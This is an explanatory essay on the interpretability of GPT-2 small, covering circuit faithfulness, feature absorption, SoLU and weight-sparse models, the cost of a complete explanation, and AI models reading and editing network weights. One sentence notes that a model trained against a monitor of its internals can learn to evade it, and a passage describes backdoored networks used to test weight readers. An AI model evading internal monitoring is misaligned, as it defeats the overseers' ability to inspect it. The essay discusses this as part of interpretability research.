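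This search kept six subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and two in the last attention layer carry the information that the subject is female to the word "lost". The remaining two, in the third MLP layer, respond to that verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

A person can take in this explanation at a glance, but it implies that none of the other subcomponents matter. Adversarial ablation tests this by looking for the most harmful combination of them to remove, and it brings the probability of "her" below 0.0005. When Braun and colleagues used adversarial ablation during the search as well, they needed 150 subcomponents:

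| Treatment of the subcomponents outside the circuit | "Her" with 6 kept | "Her" with 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down as far as the search chose | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Given random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Ablated adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

A simplified case shows how the small circuit passes the first two tests. Suppose the model is choosing between "her" and one other word, and the circuit gives "her" a logit 2 higher than the other word's. Outside the circuit, nine parts each add 1 to this lead and ten parts each subtract 1. In the full model the lead is 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, so "her" has a probability of 73%. Removing all 19 outside parts raises the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%, which makes those parts look unnecessary. When the outside parts are given random strengths, the strengths average one half, so the lead is usually about 1.5 and the test shows no problem.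 But removing only the nine helpful parts lowers the lead to 2 − 10 = −8 and the probability to 0.03%.

Braun and colleagues explain the real case the same way. The six subcomponents make "her" likely but don't suppress the pathways that predict other words. The weak test doesn't require that suppression, because it switches those pathways off.

The search also rewarded circuits for giving "her" a high probability rather than for matching the model. If a circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895 and the model gives it 0.586, the circuit's KL divergence from the model on this one prediction is at least 0.46 bits. A circuit that scores higher than its model is therefore suspect. Requiring a match would help, but parts whose effects cancel exactly would still look unnecessary.

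The small circuit has some value because it picks out pathways that the model uses. Removing just one of its attention subcomponents from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". A weak search on "The prince lost his crown" also finds six subcomponents, and running those six on the sentence about the princess gives "his". Braun and colleagues take this as a hint that the model predicts male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

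The adversarial search may exaggerate the problem, since it can combine small amounts of interference that would normally do no harm. The larger circuit lost much less under a similar attack, but the comparison favors it because the search had prepared it for such attacks. Better evidence comes from the prompt "< u , v". When Braun and colleagues removed the subcomponents through which the second attention layer writes at "v", the full model's probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. The same removal left the probability at about 1 in a circuit of 158 subcomponents with everything else switched off. Under adversarial ablation, the circuit gave 0.021, close to the full model's result. The weak test was therefore wrong about an entire attention layer, and an ordinary experiment on the full model was enough to show it.

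### Why earlier circuits may have the same fault

Braun and colleagues think this problem probably affects any study that selects parts of a network by masking the rest without adversarial ablation, including a large fraction of circuit-finding so far. One reason is that there are more than 10²¹ ways to choose six subcomponents from the 9,972 in use, and the search has to find only one for which the errors cancel. A commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* had seen the same thing when pruning decomposed models, and warns that in a large enough network one can get almost any result with very few nodes by choosing which others to ablate.

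Drori describes another loophole, which involves layer normalisation. Suppose 100 parts of a model each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the stream has a length of 50 by the last layer. Normalisation divides by the length, leaving 10/50 = 0.2. A circuit that keeps five of the parts adds only 0.5. But if pruning has also reduced the stream's length to 2.5, normalisation gives 0.5/2.5, which is again 0.2, so the five parts appear to contribute as much as all 100 did.

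To close this loophole, Drori forced the pruned model to use the normalisation scales computed in the original model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In one model they also did better on sentences unlike those used for pruning, but in a smaller model they did worse, so there must be other loopholes.

Some published circuits are more suspect than others. Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by tracing the effects of heads in the full model, so they had much less opportunity to exploit flaws in the faithfulness score than a program that tries to maximise it. The three-connection circuit that Chen and colleagues' search built around head 10.7 is more likely to be a product of those flaws.

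### How a sparsity penalty distorts features

Training a sparse autoencoder is also a search for an explanation that scores well. The sparsity penalty favours combined features, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can also make a general feature less accurate.

Suppose a model represents "this word starts with S" and "this word is *short*" as two separate directions. The first is present whenever the second is. An SAE that matched the model would use two features for the word "short". But an SAE can also add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leave the general "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. This reconstructs the model's activations equally well with one fewer active feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

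Chanin and colleagues first reproduced absorption with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. One was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered them perfectly. They then changed the second feature so that it occurred only together with the first, and the SAE stopped using the first feature whenever the second was present. This reduced the average number of active features from 0.40 to 0.35 without any loss of accuracy. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of case, so better training won't remove it.

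One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters has a feature that is active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short". The SAE has a separate feature for "short", which points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction but is active so strongly that it supplies about as much of that direction as the general feature normally would. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the "starts with S" part was removed from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

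Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Absorption is hard to notice because researchers usually describe a feature by looking at passages where it is active. "Words that start with S" fits those passages perfectly, and the mistake appears only on words where the feature should have been active but wasn't. Chanin and colleagues could find those words because spelling determines which words should activate the feature, but nobody has a list of right answers for most features of GPT-2 small.

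Decomposing weights with adversarial ablation can prevent a related problem, feature splitting, because the adversary could switch on several pieces of a split mechanism at once and make their combined output too large. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use hardly changed, whereas their transcoders used more features when more were available.

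### Making the model itself look interpretable

In 2022, Anthropic tried to design language models whose neurons would be easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual GELU function in each MLP layer with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The softmax makes the neurons compete. Four inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out roughly unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore keeps its strength, while one spread over many neurons becomes weak. The hope was that training would give each important feature its own neuron.

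On its own, SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU. They then examined 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages on which it was strongly active and spent a minute or two deciding whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that seemed interpretable rose from about 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. In a 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%.

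But the layer normalisation that restored performance could also undo SoLU's suppression of spread-out features. For example, a feature might set the inputs of 100 neurons to 1 in a layer of 3,072 and leave the rest at 0. SoLU shrinks each of those 100 values to less than 0.001, so anyone looking at the neurons would probably ignore them. Layer normalisation then divides by the spread of the values, which has shrunk by the same factor, so the feature comes out as strong as if SoLU had never shrunk it. This works as long as no single neuron is strongly active at the same time.

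Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models did this. One of them sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and the person sorting the passages knew which were which, but the effect was striking. The performance figures also suggest this, since the models lost ability when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and regained it when normalisation could restore them. They concluded that SoLU probably made some features clearer while hiding others that the model still needed. They still considered SoLU an improvement because they could understand more neurons.

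The researchers later became more pessimistic about the test. They had hoped that a neuron with a clear meaning when strongly active would usually have a clear meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when researchers try to make the strong activations clear. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though nobody trained the models on the raters' scores. Choosing a design that made strong activations clearer was enough, because ordinary training for better predictions then put information that was harder to interpret into the weak ones.

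A stricter version of the idea failed for another reason. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained with very sparse activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. This leaves no room for superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ × log₂3, or 1.19 bits. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is 1 bit. Training to predict text therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a model's design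 could not give every neuron a single meaning.

### Whether weight-sparse models could hide features

Gao's plan for an interpretable GPT-1 also depends on changing how the model is trained, so the same doubts apply. Weight-sparse training limits the number of nonzero weights but doesn't directly reward clear neurons. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a model may predict text better by using one weight for two unrelated jobs than by doing one job well and ignoring the other. Finding small circuits wouldn't rule this out, because a circuit for one task uses only one of the jobs.

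Gao and colleagues checked the parts of their circuits on ordinary code and found that only some kept a single meaning. In a few cases they also merged parts that seemed to duplicate one another and rescaled what was left. They warn that this can hide superposition, though they think it was harmless here.

Other tests are more reassuring because nobody designed the models to pass them. In the July 2026 test of single weights, reliable rules were several times as common in sparse models as in dense ones, so sparse training seems to do more than make circuits small. But SoLU gives reason to worry that the many weights without a rule contain whatever the readable ones left out. Researchers could test this by keeping only the weights with reliable rules and measuring the compute recovered. A result close to zero would mean that the readable weights explain little of what the model had learned.

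The risk is greater if researchers use an interpretability score directly in training, because a model trained against a monitor of its internals can learn to evade it.

### Defences

One defence is to keep some metrics out of the optimisation and use them only as checks. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work on SAEs but found none satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe the activations, but SAEs with hundreds of active features could score better on this measure than sparser ones that were easier to read. They instead combined reconstruction error and the number of tokens on which features were active with their own inspection and tests on toy models whose true features they knew. A poor explanation could do well on all of these only if each had a flaw that favoured it.

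A check is useful only if its flaws differ from those of the target. The search on the princess sentence optimised for a test with complete ablation and also passed a test with random ablation strengths, because opposing parts cancel in both. A check also becomes less useful if researchers revise a method every time it fails, since the check gradually becomes another target.

Adversarial ablation is a better check because it searches for the cancellations that simpler tests miss, but it is difficult to decide how thorough the search should be. A commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* recommends making the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor random interference to each text. An explanation can also become robust only to the kind of attack used to find it, so the final test should use a different and preferably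 stronger attack.

Researchers can also limit how much they optimise against a metric. Choosing the best of 16 methods by their scores applies at most 4 bits of selection, because 16 is 2⁴. Choosing the best of 10²¹ circuits can apply about 70 bits. Both choices reward some error in the metric, but the second leaves far more room for an explanation that scores well because of a flaw. This is a reason to use a strict metric to compare methods but keep it out of the training loss. The protection is weaker if researchers make thousands of these comparisons with the same metric.

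Having people predict the model's behaviour is the defence that comes closest to testing understanding. Someone studies the explanation, writes down what the model will do in a new situation, and only then runs the model, as Gao and colleagues did with long nested lists. Their prediction was correct, and because the test used no ablation, none of the loopholes above could have produced that result. But dense models make the same mistake that they predicted, so someone who had studied dense models might have predicted it without the circuit. A fair test would compare predictions from people who have the explanation with predictions from people who have seen only the model's behaviour.

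Such tests are slow and cover only the situations someone thinks of. They are best used on cases where two plausible explanations lead to different predictions, such as the same-gender sentences that exposed Drori's opposite-gender circuits.

### Climbing a metric and replacing it

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao accepts that current metrics have flaws but doesn't think the flaws are holding the field back, because researchers can replace each metric as it fails.

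The record partly supports this. In three cases, researchers learned something from a metric that failed. Elhage and colleagues found the hidden features in their own models and reported them in the same paper as the improvement. Drori published problems with the pruning of weight-sparse models about three months after Gao and colleagues introduced it. Braun and colleagues replaced random ablations with adversarial ones because random ablations were too weak a test for decomposed weights.

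Goodhart's law can apply even when scores on a metric are far from the maximum, because a search can exploit a flaw in the metric as soon as it finds one. SoLU's score of 60% was already misleading. The strictest tests were still far from solved when Drori found a 30-node circuit for a nonsensical task.

Gao's comparison with measures of AI ability also overlooks how ordinary use exposes a flawed test. When a model does well on a flawed test of programming ability, its users soon notice that its programs don't work. Nobody relies on an explanation of GPT-2 small in that way, so a wrong one could go unnoticed for years unless someone tries to disprove it. The credit Gao wants for rigour would have to extend to people who show that a leading method's score is misleading.

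Gao's plan is reasonable if researchers report a stricter metric alongside the one they are trying to improve. As long as scores on both rise, the weaker metric is probably still useful. If only the weaker metric's scores rise, the gains may have started to come from its flaws. Adversarial ablation is a good candidate for the stricter metric because researchers can adjust its difficulty. They can run the search for 20 steps, then 40, then 80, and see whether each new method holds up for more steps than the last.

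## What a complete explanation would contain and cost

Before anyone can score a complete explanation of GPT-2 small, someone has to write it. It would need at least:

- a catalogue of parts, with a way to find each one in the weights
- what makes each part active and what it adds to the stream
- which parts affect which, and how they combine at each nonlinear step
- the facts and word statistics that the model has memorised
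- a bound on the remainder, meaning how far the model's predictions can differ from the explanation's, and on which texts

The bound has to be tight, because even a tiny rise in loss can be equivalent to training the model with substantially less compute.

### How long it would be

The length depends mainly on the choice of parts. Braun and colleagues needed about 10,000 subcomponents for their four-layer model, while Cao and colleagues used 442,368 for the layers of GPT-2 small. Suppose that each part gets a description of 20 words and that any part might affect any other:

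| Parts | Number | Words | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents, if 10,000 are enough | 10,000 | 200,000 | 100 million |
| Heads and neurons | 37,008 | 740,000 | 1.4 billion |
| Cao and colleagues' components | 442,368 | 8.8 million | 196 billion |

The first row is optimistic because GPT-2 small has three times as many layers as Braun and colleagues' model. Still, the descriptions alone are short enough for one person to read. At 250 words a minute, the shortest set would take 13 hours and the longest about 15 working weeks.

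Describing the interactions would take much more work. Even at one second each, going through 100 million pairs would take 14 years of full-time work. About half of these pairs can be ruled out, since no part can affect an earlier layer, and most of the others are probably negligible. But if only 1% of the remaining 50 million matter, describing them in 20 words each would take 10 million words, 50 times as many as describing the parts. Some interactions also can't be broken into pairs. For example, what a head copies depends on a query, a key and a value together.

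### What the model has memorised

GPT-2 small has learned some things that can't be deduced from general principles, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". A complete explanation has to list them.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can memorise. They trained small models with GPT-2's design on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, and each takes 704 bits to encode, at 11 bits per token. If the trained model's predictions reduce this to 500 bits, the model has memorised the other 204. As the researchers added more sequences, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

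For GPT-2 small, that comes to about 450 million bits, or 56 megabytes. If each word of written explanation carries 10 bits, writing this down would take 45 million words, five times as many as the longest set of descriptions above.

Other set-ups give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. At that rate, GPT-2 small could store 12 megabytes.

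All these figures estimate a model's capacity rather than what GPT-2 small actually holds. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, models memorised less about individual passages once the data exceeded their capacity, and learned patterns that many passages share. They trained a model of GPT-2 small's size on 13.6 million short passages, then tried to tell from its loss whether it had seen a given passage, and did barely better than chance. GPT-2's training text was roughly ten times as long, so it probably memorised mostly word statistics, along with some passages that appeared many times.

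Word statistics have a very long tail. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had an AI model write a program that collects them from 31.8 billion tokens of text. The resulting tables take up 8 gigabytes and record, among other things, which tokens follow each sequence of up to five tokens. A network of 103 million parameters with access to the tables reached a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a similar network without them. Each doubling of the tables' size improved the results, with no sign of levelling off.

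Kim's tables are about 150 times larger than Morris and colleagues' estimate of the most GPT-2 small could hold. GPT-2 small must therefore store a condensed version, and an explanation has to describe that version, including its errors. The tables also weren't enough on their own, because Kim still had to train a network to read them, and nobody has explained that network.

### Whether a lookup table counts as understood

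Suppose someone finds that 200 neurons in GPT-2 small store a list of which surname follows which first name. A person could understand those neurons without memorizing the list, by knowing when the model uses it, how to read an entry from the weights, and that the neurons do nothing else.

Knowing the role is not enough. "It stores word statistics" is true of much of GPT-2 small but lets us predict almost nothing. A correct description of the role can also hide a strange entry. If one first name in 5,000 made the model predict an insult, "stores surnames" would still look like a good description. A program could compare each entry with counts from real text and list the exceptions for a person to examine. That person would need to understand only a short rule and a few exceptions, and could look up the rest.

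### Which inputs it has to cover

GPT-2 small can take about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different full-length inputs. An explanation could aim to cover text like the model's training data, anything a person might write, or any string of tokens.

The last of these is much harder, because random tokens can at once activate many features that seldom occur together in real text. Interference between these features, which hardly matters on ordinary text, then becomes a large part of what the model does, and the explanation has to include it.

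testingthewaters argued in November 2026 that the choice of texts decides how hard interpretability is. Models surprise the people who build them, which was one of the original reasons to look inside, so an explanation should predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. One suggested test is to invent a random process with hidden states, give the model a list of observations from it, and have it predict the next one. Stored word statistics are useless here because the pattern exists only in the prompt. An account of GPT-2 small's induction heads should predict where the model succeeds at this and where it fails.

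A reasonable standard would set the tightest bound for ordinary text and a separate bound for each unusual kind of text that people care about. For arbitrary strings, the explanation might only need a reliable test of when it stops applying.

### Who writes it and who understands it

AI agents can already write and test descriptions of neurons, as Tigges and colleagues showed on a much larger model. The descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which also have most of the effect on later layers. A complete explanation would also need to cover the weaker ones.

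A complete explanation is probably affordable. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) paid about $21 for 15 sessions in which Claude Opus 5.5 analysed language models with 7.1 million weights, or $1.40 per session. If describing one part cost as much as one session, describing all the neurons in GPT-2 small would cost about $52,000, and describing Cao and colleagues' components would cost about $620,000. These estimates are rough, because describing a neuron well might take much more or much less work.

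Nobody would closely read the descriptions of all 442,368 parts. If someone checked a random sample of 300 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole set were wrong. But 1% is more than 4,400 descriptions, and that many errors could easily hide a rare behaviour.

The person would then understand how the model is organised and could look up any detail, while machines did most of the checking. This could be enough for someone who wants reliable answers to any question about the model, as long as the tests don't depend on the same AI that wrote the descriptions. It still wouldn't satisfy a critic who wants one person to hold the whole explanation in mind.

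### Turning a transformer into a program

A program is easier to test than a catalogue because anyone can run it and compare its output with the model's. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracted such programs from small transformers with GPT-2's design. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions, another averages information from them, and a third changes the values at each position separately.

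Their method first translates the whole model into a program. The translation is exact if a fixed scale can replace layer normalisation, as in the version of GPT-2 small that Baroni and colleagues made. The program is very long because every path through the model becomes a separate variable. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines.

The method then removes whatever it can without changing the output much, and tries to replace matrices of numbers with simple operations such as "select the previous token". Three of the 16 million lines were left. They count the characters, use the counts as scores and output the prediction. A one-layer model trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program.

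Another program checks whether brackets balance when they are nested at most four deep. It averages over all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the single marker that starts every string. It allows another opening bracket only if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers

After three opening brackets and two closing ones, the shares are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so the left side is 1/6 and the right side is 4/6. In a longer string all three shares shrink together, so the comparison still works. The sparse model that Gao and colleagues studied also averaged a bracket signal, but it compared the average with a fixed threshold, so it failed on long lists.

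Huang and colleagues counted a translation as successful if it matched every prediction the model made on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all 8 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages for which the models could handle longer strings than they had trained on. Where the models could not do this, the method always failed, perhaps because those models had learned a collection of shortcuts instead of a simple algorithm.

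GPT-2 small may be closer to such a collection. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training text is so varied, though parts such as induction heads might. An exact translation of GPT-2 small would also have about 48 trillion variables, because each layer has 12 heads and multiplies the number of variables by about 13. The method prunes in stages to avoid writing them all out, but nobody knows whether a person could read the result.

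### Reading weights directly

Perhaps an AI model could read the weights directly, without the intermediate methods. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model to do this for transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the model had to compute an MLP step all at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, because it had learned to ignore the MLP's weights and guess from the step's input alone. When it was given only the matrix multiplications and ordinary code did the rest, its accuracy at simulating whole networks rose to 99%.

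This shows that a language model can extract numbers from weights, but a computer also multiplies matrices when it runs the network. Kabra and colleagues' next experiment suggests that this skill is a poor substitute for understanding. They trained readers to answer questions about harmless faults in a network's weights, such as dead neurons. They then tested the readers on backdoors, which had not appeared in the training. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer. A reader that had first learned to simulate networks rated a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one 73% of the time, compared with 81% for a reader without that training.

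*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can read weights without special training. The model correctly named the game that each of four small networks had learned to play. Goedecke (2026) replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher could do the same. The inputs had labels such as "agent", and three lines of code turn the first layer's weights into a map of the game.

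Kundu repeated the study with Claude and added controls. The test most relevant to GPT-2 small used four-layer language models with their embeddings and output matrices removed. Claude found the main induction head in all 15 attempts by multiplying weight matrices, much as the 2021 framework did. But when asked what language each model had learned, it answered "English" every time, even for models trained on Python code or romanised Japanese.

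Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern in image networks. In a network that classified satellite photos, Claude correctly linked a green feature to one of the outputs, but called that output "frog" instead of "trees" because it assumed the network had been trained on a famous set of animal and vehicle photos. Ahmed also changed the order of the outputs in a network that had been trained on those photos. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but misnamed every pair it interpreted. These were mostly single runs without tools, so they show a risk more than a fixed limit. Anyone who uses AI to describe GPT-2 small's parts should include a similar control, such as shuffling the token labels.

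### Editing and writing weights

In Takehi and colleagues' most striking result, Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the residual stream and changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The success of Astra's edit does not show that Astra understood the fault, because very different edits also work. In Kundu's version, Claude changed only the output end of the model, partly in a way that makes its choice of tokens more random, and reached up to 58.1%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, matched Astra's edit with a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights. A successful edit shows that a change is enough to stop the loops, but not how the model produces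 them.

Writing a network from scratch is a stricter test in one respect, because the writer has to supply every weight. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for recognising handwritten digits. Claude could see its results and try again up to 50 times, but could not use training or automatic search. Three runs reached 88% to 91% accuracy with detectors for lines, corners, holes and the ends of strokes.

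When a network's weights come from a readable design, we know why it works, but we still don't know whether a trained network works the same way. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) makes this point about the game-playing networks that Astra wrote, arguing that the ability to turn a hand-designed program into weights is real but is no evidence of understanding weights that came from training.

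### A ladder of tests

These experiments suggest a series of tests for explanations, from the easiest to the hardest:

| Test | How far work has got |
|---|---|
| Explain one behaviour on one kind of sentence | Several circuits in GPT-2 small, all with gaps |
| Explain one part on ordinary text | Head 10.7, for 76.9% of its direct effect |
| Predict a new behaviour before running the model | A few successes, such as the sparse model's mistakes on long lists |
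| Replace one neuron's activity with values simulated from its description | Works fairly well for strong activations in a newer model |
| Replace every part of GPT-2 small in this way at once | Not achieved |
| Turn a whole trained model into a readable program | Achieved for small transformers that each do one formal task |
| Rebuild GPT-2 small from its explanation | Not achieved |

For the last test, a team would receive the explanation but not the weights, and would have to build a program or network from it without training on text or on GPT-2 small's outputs. The result would have to match GPT-2 small's predictions, including its mistakes, because a different model could predict text equally well. The explanation would also need a length limit, because otherwise it could simply list the weights, which take about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. Morris and colleagues' estimate of 56 megabytes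 would be a sensible first limit. Most of that space would go to tables, and only a small part to text meant for a person to read.
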